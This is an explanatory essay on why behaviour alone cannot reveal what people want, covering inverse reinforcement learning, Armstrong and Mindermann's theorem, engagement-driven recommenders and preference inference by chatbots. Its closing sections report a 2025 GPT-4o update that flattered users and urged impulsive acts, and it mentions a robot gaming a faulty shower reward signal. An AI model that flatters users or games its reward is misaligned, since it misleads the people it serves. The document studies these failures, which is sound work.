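No model of human choice is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask which differences between how a person actually chooses and how the model assumes they choose would lead a program to infer the wrong reward function, even with unlimited data. Their answer depends on what the program has to get right.

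The Boltzmann model can identify the best policy for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often, even if their lapses don't follow the exponential formula. The woman could order her favourite dish 60% of the time whether it was slightly or vastly better, and the program would still identify it, though it would misjudge how much she liked it. But the condition fails if the display tempts her into usually ordering the dish she wants less.

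Sometimes the program must rank all policies correctly, for example because the best one may not be available. In that case, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β, and maximal causal entropy tolerates only a wrong weight on the bonus for unpredictability. The model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no errors, even if the program only has to find the best policy.

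None of the three standard models is reliable if the discount factor or the account of what actions lead to is wrong. In 2023, Skalse and Abate counted a reward function as either right or wrong, and supposed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a similar ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no program using a standard model can guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one will be less than 0.5.

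The woman's mornings show how a small error can matter so much. Suppose that going to the café is worth 0.5 to her and leaving it is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the machine assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives −90.5 for going to the café and +100 for walking on to the office, because −90.5 + 0.91 × 100 = 0.5. If the designers later correct the discount factor but keep these rewards, stopping at the café will be worth −90.5 + 0.90 × 100 = −0.5, and the machine will conclude that she would be better off skipping it.

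This is a worst case. A program that favoured small rewards would have settled on 0.5 and 0, and nothing would have gone wrong. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true one is still among them. That is hard to ensure. Large costs followed by large benefits look absurd as an account of stopping for coffee, but they describe training for a marathon or studying for an exam well, and a program that ruled them out would misunderstand people who do these things.

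Errors about the effects of actions can be as serious. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take it straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. The agent has the same reason to step right under either function. If every step went straight, it would want to step right under the first and avoid doing so under the second.

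Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. A woman who orders cake 51% of the time appears to prefer it by 0.04, and one who orders it 49% of the time appears to prefer salad by 0.04. These policies are almost identical but imply opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even if all the reward functions have the same overall size, because a reward function can be large as a whole while the part that affects behaviour is tiny. So the error cannot be dismissed just because little is at stake in this example.

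If a model is wrong about which options a person had, it can infer the wrong preferences from her choices. Perhaps the café had run out of salad on six of the days when the woman ordered cake. On the four days when she could have had either, she chose each twice, so her orders show no preference between them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that such errors can be catastrophic.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, who used many models of choice from behavioural psychology. They confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but found that the errors shrank as the model improved. So designers have good reason to use a more realistic model, even though they can't be sure it is accurate enough.

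### Doughnuts and the vegetarian café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) made an early attempt at greater realism in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program allowed for people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. They tested it on simple stories in which someone walks around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat.

In their model, the value of an outcome d steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting, and it can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer. With k = 1 and a delay in days, someone would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

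The same thing can happen on a walk to lunch. Each restaurant in the model provides some value on arrival and some a step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and then −6, while a vegetarian meal is worth 4 and then 4. Alice starts three steps from the doughnut shop and four from the vegetarian café. From there, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 and the meal 4/5 + 4/6 = 1.47, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the meal, one step further on, 4/2 + 4/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she didn't foresee this. Beth, who is sophisticated, does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

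Given someone's route, the program uses Bayes' rule to estimate their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness together. From Alice's route, it infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive and values the vegetarian café somewhat more than doughnuts. In the second case, her preference for the café was strong enough for her to set off towards it, but not strong enough to keep her from stopping for doughnuts. If Beth's detour takes her past a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and believed the shop was open.

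In one test, Evans and colleagues gave the program three trips by the same person, who chose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once, taking a roundabout route to the café. The program calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A program without temptation in its model inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

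The similarity between 59% and 54% is weak evidence that the program and people agree, because the first figure is the program's confidence and the second is a share of people. Also, 27 people out of 50 is too close to half to establish which way most people would lean. The results still show that many people don't simply assume that others prefer whatever they choose most often.

In two other experiments, people rated or wrote explanations for the routes. In one, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the vegetarian café gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the other, 71 people without such evidence wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs, or a preference for one doughnut shop over the other, more often than temptation. The program's three most likely explanations for each route were the same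 as theirs.

But agreement with human judges doesn't show that the program is right, since the judges could share its mistakes. The walkers were invented, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. Evans and colleagues recognise this problem and list finding a better standard as a priority. They also define a walker's real preference as what the walker would want without discounting. Someone who thinks a craving at the shop door deserves some weight could accept every calculation and still say that Alice wanted the doughnut.

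### Beliefs, learning and foresight

If Sam chooses wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado, a program that assumes she knew what it was may wrongly infer that she likes wasabi. Programs that estimate beliefs and preferences together try to avoid such errors, but different combinations of beliefs and preferences can often explain the same choices.

Suppose that salad is worth 1 to the woman in the café, stale cake is worth 0, and she can't tell whether the cake is fresh until she bites into it. If she orders cake 80% of the time, the expected value of ordering it must be 1 + 1.39 = 2.39. If she is certain that the cake is fresh, fresh cake is worth 2.39 to her. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is fresh, fresh cake must be worth about 4.8. We can't tell from her orders how much she values fresh cake unless we also know how likely she thinks it is to be fresh.

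The problem gets worse as the model grows. In a world with three situations and two actions in each, a complete record of behaviour gives three independent probabilities. The designers would have to use these to infer six rewards, a discount factor, and twelve numbers describing what the person believes each action will lead to.

Rawat and Rust describe the assumptions that economists use to fill the gap. The most common, "rational expectations", is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the café's cake is fresh half the time, the analyst assumes that the woman knows this and concludes that fresh cake is worth 4.8 to her. If she has always assumed the cake was fresh, that estimate is twice the real value. The assumption is most reasonable for people with plenty of practice and feedback, such as commuters choosing a route.

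Another approach is to assume that the rewards are known and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this with professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. Servers presumably want to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. By also restricting the form the beliefs could take, they could infer how players thought each direction of serve would affect their chances. The designers can't make such a simple assumption about lunch, because they are trying to find out what she wants.

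Beliefs also change as people learn. Suppose the woman is new to the café and will eat there ten times. Cake is worth 2.5 to her. She has never tried the soup, and thinks it equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. If she orders cake every day, she will get 25 in total. If she tries the soup first, she has an even chance of getting 40, by ordering soup every day, or 22.5, by going back to cake for the other nine lunches. The average is 31.25, so she should try the soup, even though she expects only 2 from the first bowl, less than she would get from cake. An observer who assumes that she already knows the menu will conclude that she prefers soup to cake, when she ordered it to find out whether she liked it.

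To model this properly, the program has to treat her current beliefs as part of her situation. Rawat and Rust make a related point about Matějka and McKay's theory, in which learning about the options takes attention. The theory covers a single choice, and extending it to a sequence would mean tracking beliefs that change with experience. This is hard because a woman who has tried the soup is never again in exactly the situation she was in before, so the program gets very few observations of each situation.

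Assumptions about foresight matter just as much. Suppose cake tastes better to her than salad by 3, and salad has health benefits worth h to her, which arrive later and so count for only γh when she orders. If she orders cake 80% of the time, then 3 − γh = 1.39, so γh = 1.61. The health benefits are then worth 1.8 to her if γ is 0.9, but 16 if γ is 0.1. The doctor could not have learned from her lunches whether she cared little about living longer or found cake hard to resist. He also could not have looked up the right value of γ, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate note.

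In an extreme case, the reward function can explain behaviour without assuming that the person has any foresight. Rawat and Rust point out that analysts can fit any observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If a commuter runs for the bus every evening so that she can see her children, this method would assign a high reward to the running itself. The predictions would be right until she bought a car, when the analyst would wrongly expect her to miss running for the bus.

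Analysts can sometimes estimate foresight instead of assuming it. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that the discount factor can be identified if people have rational expectations and their rewards meet certain restrictions. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts who plan different distances ahead can reveal both their discount factors and their rewards. This works when the experts want the same thing, as drivers heading for the same destination might. But two café customers who differ in how far ahead they think may well also differ in how much they like cake.

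Limited computing power has become less of an obstacle to such models. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that estimates some of them up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods and can use a neural network to represent what people want. With faster programs, researchers can compare many more accounts of the woman's beliefs, foresight and tastes, but they will still need some other reason to choose between two accounts that predict the same orders.

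## Why behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they choose

A man takes tea whenever anyone offers him tea or coffee. At least three explanations would lead to the same choices. The obvious one is that he prefers tea and picks what he prefers. He might also prefer coffee and reliably pick whatever he likes less, or he might care about neither and follow a rule his mother taught him.

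The designers of the lunch machine had a similar problem when they couldn't tell whether the cake display was tempting the woman or ordering ahead was flattering her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem affects every person and every possible want, and that more observation can't remove it.

### Behaviour as the product of two unknowns

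Armstrong and Mindermann divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. One is her reward function, R, and the other is her planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy, π. The planner contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. In symbols,

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume in his favour that he knows all of it, including what she would do in situations that never arise. He can already predict everything she does, so watching her would teach him nothing more.

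The table gives three explanations of the man who always takes tea.

| His planner | Value of tea to him | Value of coffee to him | What he takes | What a kind host would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink he values most | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Picks the drink he values least | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever he values | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

Theorem 1 of the paper says that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

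Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.
Then p(R) = π.

The planner in the proof works like the rule the man learned from his mother. It leads him to take tea whether tea is worth nothing to him or he hates it. So his behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. It rules out only planners that couldn't produce that behaviour under any reward function, such as one that always picks coffee.

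Reward shaping also leaves several reward functions that fit the same choices, but observers can often narrow those down by watching someone in a new setting. Doing so doesn't separate what the person wants from how they choose, because an unrestricted planner could produce the behaviour seen in the new setting from any reward function.

Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem either. To calculate how probable a policy is under a given reward function, an observer has to average over the possible planners:

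P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The observer therefore needs P(p), the probability of each planner, before he starts. Suppose he is 95% sure that the man picks what he values most, thinks there is a 5% chance that the man picks what he values least, and has no idea which drink the man prefers. After seeing the man choose one cup of tea, the observer should be 95% sure that he prefers tea. After ten thousand cups he should still be 95% sure, because both explanations predicted every cup, so the choices never change his original confidence in the planner.

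### How much a helper can lose

Suppose the host wants to bring the man a drink every day for ten days, and each drink is worth 1 if it is the one he prefers and 0 if it isn't. The host's regret is the value he could have provided if he had known what the man wanted, minus the value he did provide. If V_R(π) is the value of policy π under reward function R, and V*_R is the value of the best policy,

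Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V_R(π)

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on regret for machines whose reward signal may be wrong in any way whatever. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a helper who has seen only behaviour, which might be related to the person's wants in any way whatever. Whatever policy π the helper adopts,

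max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

There is always some reward function under which the helper's regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, in which the best outcomes become the worst. If the host brings tea on k of the ten days, his regret is 10 − k if the man prefers tea, and k if the man prefers coffee. These always add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5. His regret could be as high as 10 if he brings tea every day, but it will be exactly 5 if he brings each drink on five days, and no plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem about the share of the available value that a policy loses. In its example, too, the best policy alternates between two states and loses half.

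Everitt and colleagues illustrate their result with a household robot that gets the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could treat that signal as faulty and bake cakes instead. But its observations are also consistent with the cake reward being faulty and the shower reward being correct.

The bound is for the worst case among all possible reward functions, so it doesn't mean that helpers will usually do badly. A host who is 95% sure that the man prefers tea can bring tea every day with an expected regret of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. But the man's behaviour alone doesn't give the host a reason to be that sure.

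### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists always have more than one theory that fits their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The explanation that a man picks whatever he likes least sounds contrived, so perhaps a preference for simplicity would rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then construct what they call degenerate pairs of planners and reward functions, which fit a person's behaviour perfectly but give no useful information about what she wants. In one pair, every reward is 0 and the planner follows her policy. In another, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what her policy says and 0 for anything else. Under this second pair, the woman in the café orders cake on Monday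 because she wants only to follow her policy, which is to order cake on Monday.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of a person's behaviour is a million bits long. A program for a degenerate pair of planner and reward function can include that program and add a few lines, which might take 200 bits. No other pair can have a program much shorter than a million bits, because adding a short step that applies the planner to the reward function would reproduce the person's behaviour. So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.

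Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of it. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A person's behaviour might be explained by supposing that she wants good health and company and is fairly good at getting them, or that she wants illness and solitude and is remarkably bad at getting them. The second explanation can be written by adding little more than two minus signs to the first, so the two are close in length. Small differences in length can matter, since on the usual rule each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. But closeness in length doesn't show that the sensible explanation is the shorter one.

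Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the planner that just follows the policy, because it runs about as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs described so far, but it would allow a mixture in which the woman follows a rule on weekdays and is rewarded for conforming to her own habits at weekends.

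These results are less secure than Theorem 1, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a programming language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of the woman and every other account takes millions of symbols. The lengths of programs in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign take only short programs. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their results as semi-formal.

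They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments concerns anchoring, in which irrelevant information affects people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. It would also have to take a position on what is rational, which people disagree about both within and between cultures. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make these decisions, but nobody has found one.

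Critics have pointed out that the sensible pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Any program that reproduces what people pay for chocolate has to reproduce the effect of the digits, so the complexity of human biases counts against every explanation. If the woman's brain contains a set of wants and a separate process for pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

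This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't show that simplicity works as a method. A brain may not divide neatly into wants and a process for pursuing them. Even if it does, reversing the signs of both would give a pair with about as short a description.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers wants from behaviour must rely on normative assumptions about what counts as a person's real want and what counts as her mistake, which her behaviour alone cannot establish. For example, suppose a shopper pays more for chocolate because her social security number ends in 95. Most people would assume she is making a mistake, but her behaviour is equally consistent with a fondness for paying prices that resemble her number.

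Suppose the lunch machine could also give the woman a drug that made her order soup every day. Her policy includes what she would do after taking it. Most people would assume that her drugged orders did not reflect what she wanted, but her behaviour also fits the theory that she is perfectly rational and wants soup whenever she is drugged. The assumption matters because a machine that gave this theory even a small probability might drug her, if soup was easy enough to supply.

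Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further assumption. In their comparison, the policy corresponds to what is, and the reward function to what ought to be.

The comparison is only partly right. Whether tea disappoints the man is a question of fact, and evidence other than his choices might answer it. Hume's gap seems more relevant to the woman at the counter, who feels drawn to cake but thinks salad would be better. Someone could know this about her and still not know whether a helper ought to go by her feeling or her judgement.

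### Agreement, speech and brains

People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. Nearly everyone would say that Sam, who ate wasabi because she thought it was avocado, didn't want a mouthful of wasabi. If behaviour is compatible with every possible want, it may seem odd that we find these judgements so easy.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Agreement therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it does supply an assumption, or at least shows that people already share one. The assumption may well be true, since people have their own experience of wanting things and making mistakes. But agreement is limited. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about gambles like the ones that caught out Leonard Savage, respondents disagreed about which answer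 was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

If the host asks the man whether he likes tea, his answer is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes it. A man who always picks the drink he likes less might also give the answer he believes less. His "yes" is good evidence only if he usually knows what he likes and tells the truth about it. This is reasonable to assume about most people, and it rules out many planners, but it is another assumption, so the theorem still holds.

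Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very strong and loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. She decides to call. Perhaps she wants money, and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has worked out from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same choice. The theorem is only about behaviour, so it does not cover evidence from the brain.

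If we could read the algorithm Alice was using, we might be able to tell whether she wanted to win or lose. In one version, the algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is more than a half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is less than a half. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the algorithm is evidence that the theorem leaves out.

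But the algorithm helps only if we know what its parts represent. Armstrong and Mindermann's versions have labels such as "P_win", whereas the cells in Alice's brain don't. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help unless we could also translate a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. That translation would need further assumptions. Some might be ordinary scientific ones about which states cause which feelings, but others would be about which states should count as wants.

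### Learning biases instead of assuming them

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that assumed she planned well might conclude that she enjoys losing sleep over late papers. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could learn how people like her plan, without anyone listing their biases in advance.

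They tested this on simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a version whose choices were partly random, making twelve kinds in all. The program used a neural network to represent the planner and tried to work out the rewards.

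Shah and colleagues began by assuming that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They recognised that this isn't enough, because an agent that always seeks rewards behaves just like one that always avoids the opposite rewards. So they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they assumed at first that the agent planned almost perfectly, then adjusted this model of its planning to fit what it did. In the other, they trained the model on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. They scored each version by how much of the available reward someone would get by acting on the inferred rewards.

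| What the program assumed | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The rewards in some other tasks | 89.5% |
| Nearly perfect planning, then adjusted to fit | 86.4% |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7% |
| Perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Only that the agent plans the same way in each task | 2.6% |

The version in the bottom row was very bad at working out what the agents wanted but very good at predicting what they would do. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, and no other version exceeded 63.6%. The theorem leads us to expect this, because a program can fit behaviour closely with the wrong combination of planner and rewards. Good predictions of someone's choices therefore don't show designers that a machine has correctly inferred what she wants.

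Each of the more successful versions adds an assumption, so none of them refutes the theorem. These assumptions were unusually safe because the researchers had built the agents and chosen the rewards themselves. With real people, someone would have to decide which goals to treat as known. It might be reasonable to assume that tennis players want to win, but a program that learned how people plan their serves might not have learned how they choose lunch. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

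They were also disappointed by the neural network, because its imprecision seemed to outweigh the benefit of learning biases. With an exact planning method, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from the perfect planner, compared with about 86% or 87% using the network. But the exact method did far worse with some of the agents that chose partly at random, and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve kinds of agent. Better networks could reduce the imprecision, but they wouldn't remove the need for an assumption about how well people plan.

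Later work examined what an observer can learn about someone's preferences once he knows their bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her route doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist mistakenly takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so his route reveals more about what he wants. But an observer can draw this conclusion only if he already knows the person is an optimist.

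### Predicting someone whose goals are known

All three explanations of the man who takes tea predict that he will take tea tomorrow. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies almost the reverse problem. It assumes that an agent tries to maximise something the observer can measure, but that the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works. It then asks whether the observer can predict what the agent will do in a new setting.

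In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible recover. It has learned the exact outcomes of each treatment among its current patients, 40% of whom have a certain blood pressure reading. Treatment B cures everyone with that reading, while A cures half of them. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients on another drug, which gives all of them that reading.

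The system may not choose B, though that seems the obvious choice, because 60% of the original patients never had the reading. Nothing in the data shows how those patients would respond to each treatment if the drug gave them the reading. Everything the system has seen and done is consistent with believing that B would cure 80% of the new patients and A 20%, but also with believing that B would cure 40% and A 80%.

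Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in such cases. He should assume the worst case for B, in which it cures none of the patients who never had the reading while A cures all of them. B then cures 40% of all patients and A cures 20% + 60% = 80%, so he can't rule out A. If 90% of the original patients had had the reading, with the same cure rates among them, then in the worst case B would cure 90% of all patients and A would cure 45% + 10% = 55%. Since B would still do better, he could be sure that the system wouldn't choose A.

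If the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer doesn't know what the change is, he can't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour can't reveal whether a system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person's outcome would have been the same if she had belonged to another group. But behaviour can put some limits on how much harm the system believes it is causing.

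This limit differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's because the observer could resolve the uncertainty about the treatments by watching the system with the new patients. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, he already knows what the person would do in every setting and still can't tell what she wants. The two problems overlap when the system may be pursuing a goal that only resembles the one the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues find that he can still draw some conclusions if he assumes the two goals are closely related, but none about the system's choices in new settings if he assumes nothing about their relationship.

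### Whether there is a fact to discover

The theorem shows that the man's behaviour doesn't determine what he wants, but there can still be a fact about what he wants. If someone tells you that she added two numbers and got 10, you can't work out which numbers they were, but she did add two particular numbers. Likewise, if the man prefers coffee and always takes the drink he likes less, every cup of tea slightly disappoints him, whether or not anyone can tell from watching him.

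In some cases there may be no correct answer about what a person wants. Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent, may have no settled view about how to balance health against pleasure. But the evidence for that comes from psychology and from thinking about what his reasons could settle, not from the theorem, which would also hold for someone whose wants were definite.

A behaviourist can easily accept the theorem. For a behaviourist, "he prefers tea" only describes what the man chooses, so he prefers tea in every row of the table. What he feels about the tea, or how he came to choose it, is a separate question. But a host who wants to please him needs an answer to it, because in one of the rows he would rather have coffee.

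## False preferences attributed by recommender systems and language models

Social media companies use recommender systems to guess what millions of people want to see, mostly by watching what they do. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying to it, reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Ranking by engagement treats engagement as revealed preference, meaning evidence of what people want. If a user stops to read a furious argument, she will see more furious arguments.

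### When longer visits are worse visits

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare platforms to a well-meaning party host. When a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps, the host refills the bowl, though the guest may be hoping he will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

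The model divides each user into two decision-makers. One is impulsive, and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The other thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app at all, but it can close the app only when the impulsive one has lost interest. The average length of a visit, and its average value to the side that thinks ahead, are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

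value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the user still wants to be there, W is the value of what she could be doing instead, and q is the chance that she still wants more after each item. The chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. With no impulsive scrolling, she looks at ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, so a visit is worth 5 to her. The table shows what happens if the platform then changes its content.

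| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value of a visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that saw visits grow from 10 items to 14 couldn't tell from this whether it had improved them or made them almost worthless. If it kept making the content harder to put down, visits would get longer until p reached five sixths. At that point they would be worth nothing to the user, and beyond it she would quit. The model therefore predicts that people will delete their accounts when they are using them most.

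Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. If v rose by half of p in this example, visits would be worth most to her when p was about 0.55. A platform that maximised the length of visits would raise p to about 0.9, where they would again be worth nothing to her.

Like the temptation model of the cake display, this one needs the normative assumption that the user's real preferences are those of the side that thinks ahead. The formula gives no value to anything she scrolls through on impulse, so someone who thinks that idle pleasures count would say she loses less. In the model, only the side that thinks ahead decides whether to come back, which suggests that return visits are a better signal than the length of a visit. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system, designed by Agarwal and colleagues, that learns from when users return.

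### What Twitter users said they wanted

Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement could mislead a platform, but not how often it does. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to test whether the platform's algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the two sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

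Users said they wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers varied). For political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's choices less than the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people would say they wanted.

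The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

A platform that treated engagement as a measure of what users like would conclude that they like political hostility more than they say they do. That could be true, because some people may enjoy an angry tweet and be embarrassed to admit it. The differences are also averages, so they don't show which users' preferences the algorithm got wrong. But the users had no obvious reason to mislead the researchers about political tweets in particular, and the small positive result for tweets in general suggests that they weren't just criticizing whatever the algorithm picked.

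Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same twenty or so tweets by her answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from her opponents and less hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards her opponents was about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets by putting the less hostile ones first greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

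The audit describes one moment in 2023, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Bouchaud and colleagues audited Twitter around the same time and also found that its algorithm favoured emotional tweets. Guess and colleagues studied the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. They didn't test whether people wanted what they saw, so their result doesn't contradict the audit's main finding. But the result is a reason to doubt that the bad feeling people reported after reading a tweet builds up over time.

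### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering chatbot

Ratings are not necessarily a safer guide to what people want than time spent on a tweet, even though people usually think harder about rating an answer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

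OpenAI could establish some of what had happened from its own records. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its usual tests had gone well, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a launch were specifically for sycophancy.

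OpenAI was less sure about the cause. It believed several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the ratings had probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen the chatbot's memory of users worsen the problem in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. OpenAI didn't describe an experiment that removed only the ratings, so their contribution is likely but unproven.

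The ratings could have contributed by rewarding flattery. Suppose the woman asks ChatGPT whether she should leave her job to open a café, and gives a thumbs-up to an answer that calls the idea brilliant. She liked the answer when she read it. A company that trains on her rating assumes she wants this kind of answer, but she may have wanted to know whether the café would fail. Because the company trains one model on everyone's ratings, the model may also flatter people who never gave a thumbs-up to flattery. Testing the new model on users may not reveal the mistake, since they can like it for the same reason that people liked the flattering answers.

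### Unsupported claims and false ones

Many chatbots now keep notes about each user and consult them in later conversations, which lets them attribute preferences to individuals. These attributions can be false, or they can be unsupported, meaning that the evidence gives too little reason to believe them. The two errors are easy to confuse.

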